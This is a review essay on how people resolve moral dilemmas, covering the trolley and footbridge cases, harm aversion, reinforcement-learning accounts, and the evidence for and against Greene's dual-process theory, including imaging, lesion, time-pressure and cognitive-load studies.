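# How people resolve moral dilemmas, and what an agent built to decide as they do should model

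## What a moral dilemma is and what it means to resolve one

A moral dilemma is a choice in which there are strong moral reasons against every available option. Philosophers have discussed such conflicts since Plato, and psychologists now study how people resolve them, mostly by asking volunteers about short invented cases. One of the best-known real examples comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), which describes a student who came to him for advice during the war. The student wanted to go to England and join the Free French Forces to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother lived alone with him and largely for him, and his leaving would plunge her into despair. He was sure to help her if he stayed, whereas leaving would serve a whole nation but might achieve nothing, since he could be stuck indefinitely in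 a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

Sartre thought that no doctrine could settle the matter. Christian doctrine requires the student to love his neighbour, but both his mother and the soldiers have a claim to that love. Kant tells him never to treat people merely as means, but he risks doing so whichever he chooses. The student therefore fell back on his feelings. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, he would stay; if not, he would go. Sartre asked how he could know that his love was that strong. He could show this only by staying, so he would be arguing in a circle if he then cited his love to justify staying. Sartre also concluded that our deeds form our feelings, so we cannot consult our feelings as a guide beforehand.

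This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it probably claims too much. People can say how they feel before they choose, and their answers may predict what they do. Still, anyone who studies such decisions should take the warning seriously, because a strong attachment that a person reports after choosing an option may have come from the choice.

### Trivial trade-offs, genuine dilemmas and ultimate dilemmas

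Psychologists often use the term "moral dilemma" for any choice in which serving one moral value means sacrificing some of another. In the review chapter *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane object that this definition is far too broad. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you see a child collapse in the street. Keeping the promise and helping the child both have moral value, and you can't do both. Yet nobody would call this a dilemma, because you know at once what to do and have no reason to be troubled by it afterwards. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call such a choice a trivial trade-off.

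A genuine dilemma, on their account, has to meet two conditions. There must be at least one strong moral reason against each option, and it must be in some sense appropriate to feel torn, both about what to do and about whatever one ends up doing. A person can face a dilemma without being in doubt. Their example is a soldier who leaves injured civilians to die because helping them would endanger his comrades and break his orders. He may be certain that he is right, but he is still doing something that would be terrible in ordinary life, and we would think less of him if it didn't trouble him.

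The second condition concerns what a person ought to feel, which may differ from what he does feel. A soldier still faces a dilemma if he is too jaded to care about the civilians, and guilt over a missed coffee doesn't create one, however strong it is. Experimenters can only observe what people actually feel, so Demaree-Cotton and Kahane allow that, for research purposes, it may be enough to study the situations that most people in a population experience as dilemmas.

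Many philosophers use the term more strictly, for situations in which every option is wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call these ultimate dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Dilemmas* gives the conditions: the agent ought to do each of two actions and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. This case fails the last condition because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon. The soldier's case fails it too, if his duty to his comrades prevails. The standard candidate for an ultimate dilemma is Sophie's, in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A concentration camp guard orders her to pick which of her two children will die, and if she refuses, both will. Ranking moral rules doesn't help her, because the same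 rule, to save her child, applies to both children.

Philosophers have long disputed whether ultimate dilemmas exist, and part of the dispute is over a short proof that they don't. In an ultimate dilemma, the agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. The proof adds two principles that seem plausible. The first is that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both, so the agent ought to do both A and B. The second is that "ought" implies "can", so the agent can do both, which contradicts the description of the case. Some philosophers conclude that there are no ultimate dilemmas, and that Sophie's real obligation is to save one child or the other, just as a lone rescuer who can save only one of two drowning people ought to save one or the other. Others are more certain that ultimate dilemmas exist than that both principles are true, so they reject one of the principles.

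Psychologists can study choice without answering this question, but they can't ignore the distinction between a right option and the lesser of two wrongs, because ordinary people seem to draw it. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite work by Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein in which some participants, when given the chance, judged both options wrong. They also cite Royzman and colleagues, who found that people with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge both options permissible. An experimenter who offers only "do it" or "don't" will record the same answer from someone who thinks the option is right and someone who thinks it is the lesser of two wrongs.

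### The switch, the footbridge and the crying baby

Most of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the standard form of two of the three most familiar cases, building on Philippa Foot's earlier case about the driver of a runaway trolley. In Thomson's switch case, the driver has fainted and the trolley is heading for five workmen. A passer-by can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him and save the five.

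The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but people judge them differently. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she asked about the footbridge said one may not push the man. Later samples are less unanimous. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, cites earlier research in which about four-fifths of people typically favoured pulling the lever and about half favoured pushing the man. Across countries, people tend to rank the two cases in the same order but accept the sacrifice at different rates. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, a project led by Bago found more support for the sacrifice at the switch than on the footbridge in all 45 countries where it ran. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to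 three dilemmas and likewise found one qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied widely. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, the main difference in those data is that people in Eastern countries accepted the sacrifice less often than people in Western ones.

In the crying-baby case, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby begins to cry. Unless its mother smothers it, the soldiers will find and kill them all. This differs from the trolley cases because the baby will die whatever she does, she is its mother, and smothering it would also save her own life.

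Researchers conventionally call harming one person to save several the "utilitarian" response and refusing to do so the "deontological" one. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, while deontological theories hold that we are bound by duties and prohibitions even when breaking them would do more good. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, classified a judgment as utilitarian if the participant called the act morally acceptable and as deontological if the participant called it unacceptable.

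But the label given to an answer does not show how the person reached it. Thomson would throw the switch, so a researcher would score her as utilitarian. Her reason, however, is that the passer-by redirects a threat that already exists, by means that violate nobody's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge violates his. She says that saving five lives is not enough to justify killing one, and that "rights trump utilities". A mother who smothers her baby to save her own life would get the same score.

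There is evidence that this happens in practice. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a study of people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, distinguishes people who choose the sacrificial option because they deliberate more from those who choose it because they feel less concern for the victim. Refusals can also have different causes. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite experiments in which people rejected the sacrifice more often when they believed others were watching, which may have more to do with wanting to look kind than with any theory of duty. Dual-process theory holds that automatic emotional responses and controlled reasoning compete to produce moral judgments. These findings count against inferring that from people's answers alone, because researchers have to measure the processes to know which was at work.

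### Judging, choosing and carrying out

"Resolving" a dilemma can mean judging which option is right or less wrong, choosing one (forming the intention to take it), or carrying out that choice. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a typical sequence from recognising the conflict, through judgment and choice, to moral residue, the guilt or unease that can remain even when the person still believes she chose the best option. They add that the order is not strict, since a person may revise her judgment to fit a choice she has already made.

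Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. Sartre's student might judge that he ought to fight and still choose to stay, because he can't bear to tell his mother. Or he might choose to go, reach the camp in Spain, and turn back after a month. In the crying-baby case the steps all happen within a minute, but the mother could still decide to keep her hand over the baby's mouth and then take it away.

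Experimenters don't always ask about the same step. In the study of adolescents, participants judged whether the act was morally acceptable. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* describes the crying-baby question as whether participants would sacrifice the baby, which calls for a prediction of their own choice. Both kinds of answer are labeled "utilitarian", and neither requires anyone to act. The standard format also removes options that people would look for outside the laboratory. Someone who refuses to sacrifice the one could keep searching for another way to save the five, or try to make amends to them afterwards.

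Besides the choice itself, researchers mainly record how long people take, how confident they are, and what emotions they report. Together, these measures identify genuine dilemmas. In the studies that Demaree-Cotton and Kahane review, serious conflicts produced slower responses, lower confidence and more negative emotion than trivial trade-offs did. Krosch, Figner and Weber asked participants which values would guide their decision. The more participants also endorsed values that favored the option they rejected, the harder the choice was and the more they expected to worry that it had been a mistake.

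Each measure is ambiguous on its own. A slow answer may mean careful reasoning, or going over the same considerations without progress. People may also answer slowly out of good manners, because others are outraged when someone settles such questions easily, especially when the choice involves protected values, which people say they would not trade for any benefit. The soldier who leaves the civilians behind may be wholly confident in his choice and still deeply distressed, so his confidence would not show that the conflict was over.

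### Three claims about emotional commitment

One natural view is that people waver over a dilemma and then settle it by becoming emotionally committed to one side. The field has no standard definition of emotional commitment, but a workable one is a felt attachment to one option that makes it harder to switch to another. Even with that definition, the view includes at least three claims, about different moments in the decision.

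One possibility is that emotion draws people towards an option, or away from one, before they have weighed anything. Testing this requires measuring the emotion before the choice. Changing the emotion and seeing whether the choice changes is a better test, since a person may recoil from pushing the man because she has already concluded that it is wrong.

Another is that attachment to an option grows while the person is deciding, and that this growth ends the conflict. To show this, a researcher has to measure attachment and conflict repeatedly during the decision and find that attachment rises before the conflict subsides. If attachment rises only after the person has finished weighing the reasons, it is a result of the resolution and can't explain it.

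The remaining claim is that attachment keeps a choice in place after the person has made it. Researchers can test this by giving people a chance to change their minds, ideally with a new reason to do so, and seeing whether the more attached are slower to switch. They also need to rule out other reasons for sticking with a choice. The student in the Spanish camp, for example, might press on because he still thinks he is right, or because he would be ashamed to go home, without feeling any special attachment to the Free French.

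Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The mother may feel an overwhelming pull against smothering her child and do it anyway, in which case the pull was real but did not decide the matter. Someone else may begin with no leaning and become attached to one option while deciding. A third person may decide coldly and grow attached only afterwards, when she has to live with what she did. Sartre and his student were in effect disagreeing about this. The student hoped that a feeling he already had would make the choice for him, and Sartre answered that the feeling would come from what he did. If the student were devoted to his chosen side a year later, that would be consistent with both views.

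## How emotional reactions enter the decision

The feeling that psychologists have studied most in moral dilemmas is harm aversion, which *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* defines as a distaste for harming others. Unlike the love that Sartre's student had for his mother, it pushes a person away from one option without attaching her to the alternative. Someone who can't bring herself to push the man off the footbridge may feel no attraction to letting five workmen die.

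### From perceived harm to a reluctance to act

On the usual account, a person who notices that an option involves hurting somebody has an unpleasant reaction before she has worked out whether the harm might be justified. This reaction makes her less willing to choose the option. Many psychologists use this account to explain why people respond differently to the footbridge and switch cases. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes the influential hypothesis that cases like the footbridge produce stronger emotional responses than cases like the switch.

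In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) looked for physical signs of the emotional reaction by measuring peripheral vasoconstriction, a narrowing of the blood vessels away from the body's core that often accompanies stress. Participants who reacted more strongly on this measure were less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma. The researchers also had participants perform pretend harmful actions, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, after telling them that the actions would cause no harm. Participants' blood vessels narrowed significantly more when they performed these actions than when they watched pretend harmful actions, and also more than when they performed equally strenuous actions that did not simulate harm.

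Participants knew that nobody would be hurt, so they can't have been reacting to an expected injury. The comparison with watching suggests that the sight of a mock shooting was not the main cause, and the matched actions rule out exertion. So something about performing the act oneself seems unpleasant. The experiment doesn't show what that is, because a person who pulls the trigger may also picture the wound more vividly than a bystander.

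Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, distinguish an aversion to an action from an aversion to its outcome. Concern about outcomes does not easily explain why people refuse to push a man onto the track to save five workmen, because anyone moved only by the thought of people dying should want to save the five. An empathic person might still refuse if she feels more for the man beside her than for the workmen. But if she finds pushing a man aversive in itself, she has a reason to refuse that does not depend on how many people are on the track.

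Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate the two aversions with a questionnaire. Some items asked about witnessing other people's pain, such as seeing someone fall down stairs. Others asked about acts that are unpleasant but harmless, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife. The researchers found that people's refusals in personal dilemmas depended on their aversion to the action. Their article for The Jury Expert extends this to judgments of other people. If you hear that Stan pushed an elderly lady to her death, you may imagine pushing her yourself and condemn him because the thought repels you.

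Other findings suggest that concern for victims matters as well. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, a 2017 study, participants who faced the dilemma in virtual reality accepted the sacrifice more often than those who only judged it on paper, even when accepting it meant pushing a device that felt like a human body. Aversion to the physical act should have made them accept it less often. Perhaps this is because people in a simulation can see the victims, and watching several people die is worse than performing a simulated push. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025), people who were less averse to harming others also had less empathic concern and were worse at taking another's perspective. Their aversion was unrelated to their executive functioning, the abilities used in planning and self-control. The sample was small, but this result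 counts against the idea that people who harm others readily are simply failing to restrain themselves.

### How an act could become aversive

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, and Cushman (2013), in *Action, outcome, and value*, draw on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment, to explain why people may dislike performing a normally harmful act even when it can do no harm. A learner can evaluate an action in two ways. Model-free learning stores a value for the action itself, based on how well it has turned out in the past. Model-based learning uses knowledge of cause and effect to predict what the action would lead to now, and values the action by that outcome.

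A stored value, often called a cached value, changes a little after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a child starts with a neutral value of 0 for pushing people. Each push ends in tears and a scolding, worth −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one push, to −3.6 after two and to about −8.9 after ten. Years later, on the footbridge, pushing still carries that value. The number of workmen on the track makes no difference to it, because the stored value contains no information about why pushing turned out badly. A model-based evaluation instead predicts the outcome of each action. If each death counts as −1, pushing is worth −1 and standing still is worth −5, so pushing is better.

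This would explain the fake gun, because firing at someone's face has a bad stored value, and knowing that the gun is fake changes the forecast but not that value. As Ayars (2016) presents Cushman's proposal, the conflict is between two things that people value, outcomes and actions, rather than between emotion and controlled thought. That seems an improvement, since a person with no feelings about the five workmen would have no reason to count them.

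But hardly anyone has learned from experience what happens when you shoot people or push them off bridges. The stored value would have to carry over from milder acts, like shoving another child, or come from what people have seen and been told. Some of the aversion may instead not be learned this way at all. Crockett adds a third system, called Pavlovian, that responds reflexively to rewards and punishments.

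Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested what people learn from seeing how their moral choices turn out. Participants made 13 choices between following a moral rule and breaking it for a greater benefit, and saw the result of each choice before making the next. For one group, breaking the rule always turned out well. In the first experiment, the share of this group who broke it rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. For the other group, following the rule always turned out well, and the share who broke it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%.

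If participants had been changing the stored values of harmful acts, their feelings about those acts should have changed too. In the second experiment, participants therefore imagined doing typically harmful things that would do no harm in this case, such as shooting a prop gun. The two groups' feelings hardly differed (d = 0.06, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference), so there was no sign that the stored values had changed. The groups did differ in their expectations, as each thought that the kind of choice that had gone well for it was more likely to go well again. People may still acquire aversions to harmful acts in childhood, since 13 written stories are a weak influence compared with years of real quarrels. But there is still little direct evidence that stored values cause refusals in moral dilemmas.

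### Dual-process theory and the brain studies

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues built dual-process theory around the same contrast between the switch and the footbridge. They proposed that a person considering the footbridge has an automatic emotional response against pushing, while slower controlled reasoning favours pushing because it would save more lives. If the emotional response is strong, she usually refuses, and she must overcome it to accept the sacrifice. At the switch, the emotional response is weak, so the reasoning meets little resistance. The theory therefore claims both that there are two kinds of process and that each tends to favour a particular answer. Greene and Young (2020) more cautiously describe moral thinking as the work of many brain systems, none of which so far appears to be specifically moral, with automatic processes often competing with controlled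 ones.

Even if the theory is right about the footbridge dilemma, it can't explain why every dilemma is hard. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane give the example of a hospital director who has one liver for transplant and must choose between two dying boys who need it. The same value is at stake on both sides, and presumably the same mechanisms process it, so emotion and reasoning aren't in conflict.

The early evidence came from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood oxygen to infer which brain areas are more active. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a highly critical review, describes the main studies. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people while they answered non-moral dilemmas, "personal" moral dilemmas like the footbridge and "impersonal" ones like the switch. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal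 cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which researchers at the time associated with emotion. The impersonal ones produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas associated with working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Participants were also slow to call the personal sacrifices appropriate, and the researchers took this as a sign that the participants were overcoming an emotional response.

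This experiment compared types of dilemma, so it did not show that people who accepted the sacrifice used their brains differently from people who refused. In 2004, Greene and colleagues compared acceptances and refusals within the personal dilemmas. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which they associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control, was more active when people accepted the sacrifice. The anterior cingulate cortex, an area linked to conflict, was more active during difficult personal dilemmas, such as the crying baby, than during easy ones. But as Quinlan and Cohen point out, the researchers did not report a matching increase in emotional areas when people refused. In fact, one area associated with emotion was more active when people accepted. Greene and colleagues acknowledged that this challenged any simple pairing of acceptance with cognition and refusal with emotion.

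In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues gave dilemmas adapted from Greene's to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes that researchers believe is important for emotion. In the high-conflict personal dilemmas, the patients accepted the sacrifice more often than matched participants did. Imaging can only show that an area is active while someone decides, whereas a change in decisions after damage suggests that the area contributes to them. However, the study included only six patients with this damage, and researchers cannot assign brain damage at random.

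Researchers also disagreed about what the result meant. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza argued that it contradicted the theory, because the damage affected frontal areas that were supposed to support acceptance. Greene replied that the relevant damage was to the medial part. He argued that the patients lacked the emotional response to pushing, so they did not have to overcome it, and that the areas they needed for reasoning were intact.

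### Quinlan and Cohen's objections

Quinlan and Cohen mainly object that researchers classified people's answers by the theory they were testing, crediting every "utilitarian" answer to reasoning and every "deontological" one to emotion. They argue that this is legitimate only if people use no other way of deciding, each process always produces the answer credited to it, and people never make mistakes in applying either. In their example, half the participants accept the sacrifice at the switch and half refuse. On the standard reading, half relied on reasoning and half on emotion. But the same result could come from people answering at random, or from people who all reasoned about consequences and got it wrong half the time. If researchers use the theory to interpret the answers, no pattern of answers can count against it.

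The objection is right about individual answers, and Thomson's own view of the switch is another reason for caution about them. But requiring error-free reasoning seems too strict for comparisons between groups. If reasoning about consequences makes people more likely to accept the sacrifice without guaranteeing that they will, a difference between two groups may still tell us something about how they reason. The lesion result can also be stated without the disputed labels: patients with damage to a certain area were more willing to harm one person to save several. They may have lost an emotional reaction, or they may have answered more erratically, which would also lead them to accept more often an option that others usually reject.

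Another objection to the imaging studies is the problem of reverse inference. Activity in an area linked to a process is not enough to show that people were using that process if the area also takes part in others, as most of these areas do. Researchers now treat several of the "emotional" areas from 2001 as part of the default mode network, which is often more active when people are not occupied with an external task. Quinlan and Cohen cite work by Sormaz and colleagues in which activity in this network was related to how much detail people held in mind, not to the emotional tone of their experience. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is also involved in working memory and many kinds of decisions.

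Some of the extra brain activity in Greene's 2001 study may also have been a response to gruesome stories. Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, note that all the personal dilemmas in Greene's set appear to involve physical harm, while only half the impersonal ones do. One of the personal dilemmas involves cutting off a man's head, while one of the impersonal ones is about voting for an environmental policy. Participants confirmed that the personal dilemmas were more harmful and more graphic. Kahane and Shackel also showed five professional philosophers the version of the set that Koenigs and colleagues had used, and the philosophers thought that fewer than half of the dilemmas involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

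Greene gave up part of the theory before this review appeared. His commentary *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) responds to the psychologist Wim De Neys, who had questioned whether the two competing responses to a sacrificial dilemma come from a fast process and a slow one. Greene finds that case compelling, and then asks whether there are two processes at all or only two intuitions. He thinks there are two processes, mainly because he takes lesion studies as strong evidence that distinct processes generate an emotional and a rational response. He concludes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

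Falling back on lesion studies is reasonable, since reverse inference is much less of a problem for them than for imaging. But the argument then depends heavily on what the damage does to a person. Showing that the patients accepted the sacrifice because they felt less would require measuring their reaction to each dilemma and finding that the missing reaction accounted for the changed answer. Quinlan and Cohen have made a stronger case that the evidence is weak than that emotion plays no role. Cohen also has a rival account, psychological value theory, in which people compare how much they value what each option would save.

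### Whether the stronger feeling wins

The simplest view of emotion's role is that people feel some aversion to each option and avoid the one they feel worse about. If so, a person's feelings about both options should predict her choice.

Experimenters have tried changing people's feelings directly, and *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012) lists several results. Disgust made people harsher about immoral behaviour in general. Amusement made breaking a moral rule seem more acceptable, while a feeling of moral elevation made it seem less so. Amusement and elevation are both pleasant, so their opposite effects can't be explained just by a good mood cancelling out a bad feeling about the act. In another experiment, stress made people less willing to accept the sacrifice in personal dilemmas, but stress may interfere with reasoning as well as heighten emotion. According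 to Horne and Powell, attempts to shift judgments of moral dilemmas by inducing an unrelated emotion have produced inconsistent results.

Emotion may also enter the decision through deliberation. Several theories of decision-making hold that people imagine how they would feel after choosing each option and pick the one they expect to feel less bad about. This is quite different from recoiling at the thought of pushing someone, because a person who expects to feel guilty is predicting her guilt and weighing it alongside the other consequences.

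In *Will I Regret It?*, Pletti, Lotto and colleagues (2016) had 51 young adults each read 40 sacrificial dilemmas. In some, killing one person was the means of saving the others, as in the footbridge case, and in some it was a side effect, as in the switch case. After each choice, participants rated how much anger, disgust, guilt, shame and regret they felt, from 0 to 6. The researchers then described what would have happened under the other option, and participants rated how they would have felt if they had chosen it.

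In both kinds of dilemma, participants tended to choose the option with the weaker negative emotions. But the choices don't fit the simple view. In the switch-type dilemmas, participants associated more guilt, shame and disgust with killing the one than with letting the others die, yet the estimated probability of choosing to kill was 0.82. Anger and regret at not having acted favored killing, so perhaps they outweighed the other feelings. That explanation gives some feelings more weight than others, however, and the simple view includes no rule for doing so.

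The emotions also did not account for the difference between the two kinds of dilemma. In footbridge-type dilemmas, the probability of choosing the sacrifice was only 0.23. When Pletti and colleagues controlled for the difference in guilt between the options, each extra point of guilt attached to the sacrifice lowered the odds of choosing it by about a quarter. With guilt held constant, moving from a switch-type to a footbridge-type dilemma lowered the odds by about 92%. Guilt would have to rise by more than eight points to have the same effect. The gap between the two kinds of dilemma was similarly large after controlling for the other emotions.

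A more serious problem is that participants rated their emotions after they had chosen. Pletti and colleagues use the ratings to infer what emotions participants had anticipated, but someone who has just decided to kill one person may play down her guilt because she needs to feel that she chose well, which is the worry Sartre had about his student. The researchers also recorded a brain signal that builds up before a voluntary movement, hoping it would reflect emotional conflict before the choice. They found no significant relationship, although the data were too ambiguous to rule one out.

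Horne and Powell had participants rate their current emotions, read one dilemma, rate their emotions again and only then judge how appropriate the action was. In the first experiment, which used Greene's original dilemmas, participants whose anger and disgust rose more were slightly less approving (r = −0.18), but changes in guilt and general negative feeling did not reliably predict judgments. The researchers then wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed only in how direct the action was. In one pair, an astronaut has to die so that a fire-safety system can save the rest of the crew of a space station. You either push him back into the module or press a switch that seals the door before he reaches it.

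With 616 participants and the matched dilemmas, the relationship was weaker still. Anger and disgust had a correlation of −0.11 with judgment and accounted for about 1% of the variation in judgments. For guilt, the correlation was practically zero. Participants' gender predicted their judgments better than any of the emotion scales did. The personal and impersonal versions now produced very similar emotions, yet participants still judged the personal versions less acceptable, at 2.98 against 3.75 on a six-point scale. Anger and disgust explained only about 4% of that gap.

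These results agree with most of the earlier work. Pletti and colleagues list five studies in which participants reported their emotions during the task. Only Horne and Powell's found any association between those emotions and moral judgments, and none found an association with choices. In a separate study by Krosch and colleagues, people who said they had relied on their emotions were more likely to protect civilians than to preserve military neutrality, but the difference in how the two options made people feel did not predict what they chose.

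Pletti and colleagues may have found a clearer relationship partly because they asked about each option separately. Horne and Powell asked how people felt after reading the story, and a participant who says she is upset may be upset about the astronaut, about the crew, or about having to choose. Her answer doesn't show which option the feeling counts against, so the measure probably understates emotion's influence. It would also miss any reaction that people can't report, perhaps including the one that Cushman and colleagues detected in the blood vessels. In Pletti and colleagues' study, participants' choices may have shaped their ratings and so inflated the relationship. A better experiment would give the same people many dilemmas, ask how they feel about each option before they choose, and record their bodily reactions.

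The evidence so far fits a modest role for emotion better than a decisive one. People seem to find it unpleasant to harm others with their own hands, and this makes some of them less willing to do it. But they often choose the option they would feel guiltier about, and they judge pushing someone and flipping the switch differently even when the two upset them about equally.

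## Whether reasoning overrides a first emotional answer

In the original dual-process theory, the feeling against pushing the man comes first, and people accept the sacrifice only if slower reasoning then overrides it. This is a stronger claim than that emotion and reasoning both contribute to the answer, because they could do so at the same time.

If reasoning overrides a first emotional refusal in dilemmas like the footbridge, people should take longer to accept the sacrifice than to refuse it, because accepting requires an extra step. They should accept it less often when rushed or busy with another task, because they are then less likely to complete that step. When they change their minds while deciding, they should mostly move from refusing to accepting.

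### How long people take

The first evidence for an override came from Greene's 2001 imaging study, in which participants took longer to approve of personal harms than to disapprove of them. *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) traced this difference to a few items. Participants rejected the harm in these items quickly and reliably because it did no compelling good for anyone else.

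Such items can make acceptance look slower than refusal even when no single dilemma takes longer to accept than to refuse. Suppose participants take six seconds over each of ten real dilemmas, whatever they answer, and refuse half the time. If the test also includes five cases that they always refuse in three seconds, the average refusal takes 4.5 seconds, while the average acceptance still takes six.

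In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that the original result was an artifact. In the dilemmas that actually set saving more lives against harming someone, people took as long to approve the harm as to reject it. He argued that this did not undermine the whole theory, because other evidence supported it.

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes later work that suggests a simpler explanation of response times. Baron and colleagues found that people typically refuse the footbridge sacrifice faster than they accept it, but that the difference disappears in dilemmas that split opinion evenly. People seem to be slow to give an unusual answer, whichever it is. Baron and Gürçay then combined 26 experiments and concluded that response time does not reliably predict which answer a person gives.

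The response times in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* fit this explanation. Students with no time limit took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer the footbridge question after reading the story, and only 15% accepted the sacrifice. They took 6.4 seconds over the crying baby and 7.1 over Sophie's choice, where about 40% accepted. The footbridge is the theory's standard example of a conflict between feeling and reasoning, yet most of these students apparently found it easy.

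### Time pressure and mental load

Greene's reply relied heavily on a newer experiment. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) gave 82 people personal dilemmas in which the harm would clearly serve a greater good. The text appeared on a screen one character at a time, with a stream of digits running beneath it. In one condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This extra task, known as cognitive load, was meant to use up some of the attention that reasoning needs.

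The extra task slowed acceptances by about three-quarters of a second but did not slow refusals. Participants accepted the sacrifice just as often with the task as without it. Quinlan and Cohen report that the researchers had predicted the task would make acceptances slower, rarer or both, so they could count the slowing alone as a success. The slowing does suggest that accepting draws more on controlled thought than refusing does. But if people must override a first refusal to accept, some of them should have failed when distracted, and acceptances should have been rarer. Perhaps the people who needed longer took longer and reached the same answer.

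Greene also divided the participants by how often they accepted. Without the extra task, those who accepted often were quicker to accept than to refuse, while those who accepted rarely were quicker to refuse. He suggested that some additional process speeds up acceptances in people who favor them, but people may simply be quicker to give the answer they usually give.

In two experiments, with 67 and 80 participants, Suter and Hertwig found that people who had to answer quickly or intuitively accepted the sacrifice less often. This happened only in dilemmas where someone uses personal force to harm another person intentionally, as the theory predicts. But *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* points out that participants had up to 35 seconds to read each story and could have used some of that time to decide.

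*Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* therefore controlled reading speed by scrolling the text, and gave one group of students about 4.4 seconds to answer. These students accepted the sacrifice less often than students with unlimited time. Rushed people might say "no" to everything, so a second experiment asked some participants whether it was appropriate to refuse the sacrifice, making "no" the answer that accepted it. Time pressure again reduced acceptance. Other results fitted the theory less well. Whether a dilemma involved personal force or intentional harm did not predict how much conflict it caused, as measured by slow answers and disagreement between participants. In a third experiment, participants rated pleasant photographs before answering. This should have weakened their bad feelings about the harm and made them more willing to accept it, but they refused more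 often.

Tinghög and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with 1,413 participants in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the first, 1,102 people judged four dilemmas. Half had to answer each one within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. In the second, some of the 311 students answered after a tiring attention task or while remembering seven-digit numbers. The rest did an easier version of the task. The dilemmas were the switch, the footbridge, a hospital case in which a watchman can divert deadly fumes from three patients to one, and an overloaded lifeboat that will sink unless someone throws an injured passenger overboard.

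| Percentage who judged the sacrifice right | After a delay | Under time pressure | Easy task | Mental load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 59 | 66 | 72 | 67 |
| Footbridge | 15 | 25 | 11 | 9 |
| Fumes | 55 | 59 | 80 | 69 |
| Lifeboat, passenger will die anyway | 51 | 46 | 70 | 73 |
| Lifeboat, passenger could survive | – | – | 18 | 23 |

Across all the dilemmas, neither time pressure nor cognitive load had a significant effect. People accepted 48.6% of the sacrifices under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay. On the switch and the footbridge, time pressure significantly increased acceptance, which is the opposite of what the override claim predicts. Some rushed participants may have misread the footbridge story or answered carelessly, which would move the share giving a rare answer closer to 50%. That can't explain the result on the switch, where time pressure moved acceptance further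 from 50%. Load significantly reduced acceptance in the fumes case, as the theory predicts, but not in any other.

Answers differed far more between the two lifeboat versions than they did with load or time pressure in either experiment. About 70% of the students in the easy-task condition accepted the sacrifice when the injured passenger was going to die whatever happened. In another group at the same university, who read that he could survive, 18% did.

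Some smaller load experiments did find the predicted drop. According to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, people in several studies accepted fewer sacrifices while memorizing patterns of dots or strings of digits. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) combined 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in all. The studies used load, time limits, tiring or stressful tasks, and instructions or exercises meant to make people think more carefully or more intuitively. Rehren included only studies that asked what one should do, not what participants would do.

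The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but it was tiny and narrowly missed statistical significance (g = 0.06, p = 0.057). On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of that size would change only two or three answers in a hundred, and an effect at the top of the 95% confidence interval (0.12) would change only about five. The effect was not significant for personal dilemmas alone either.

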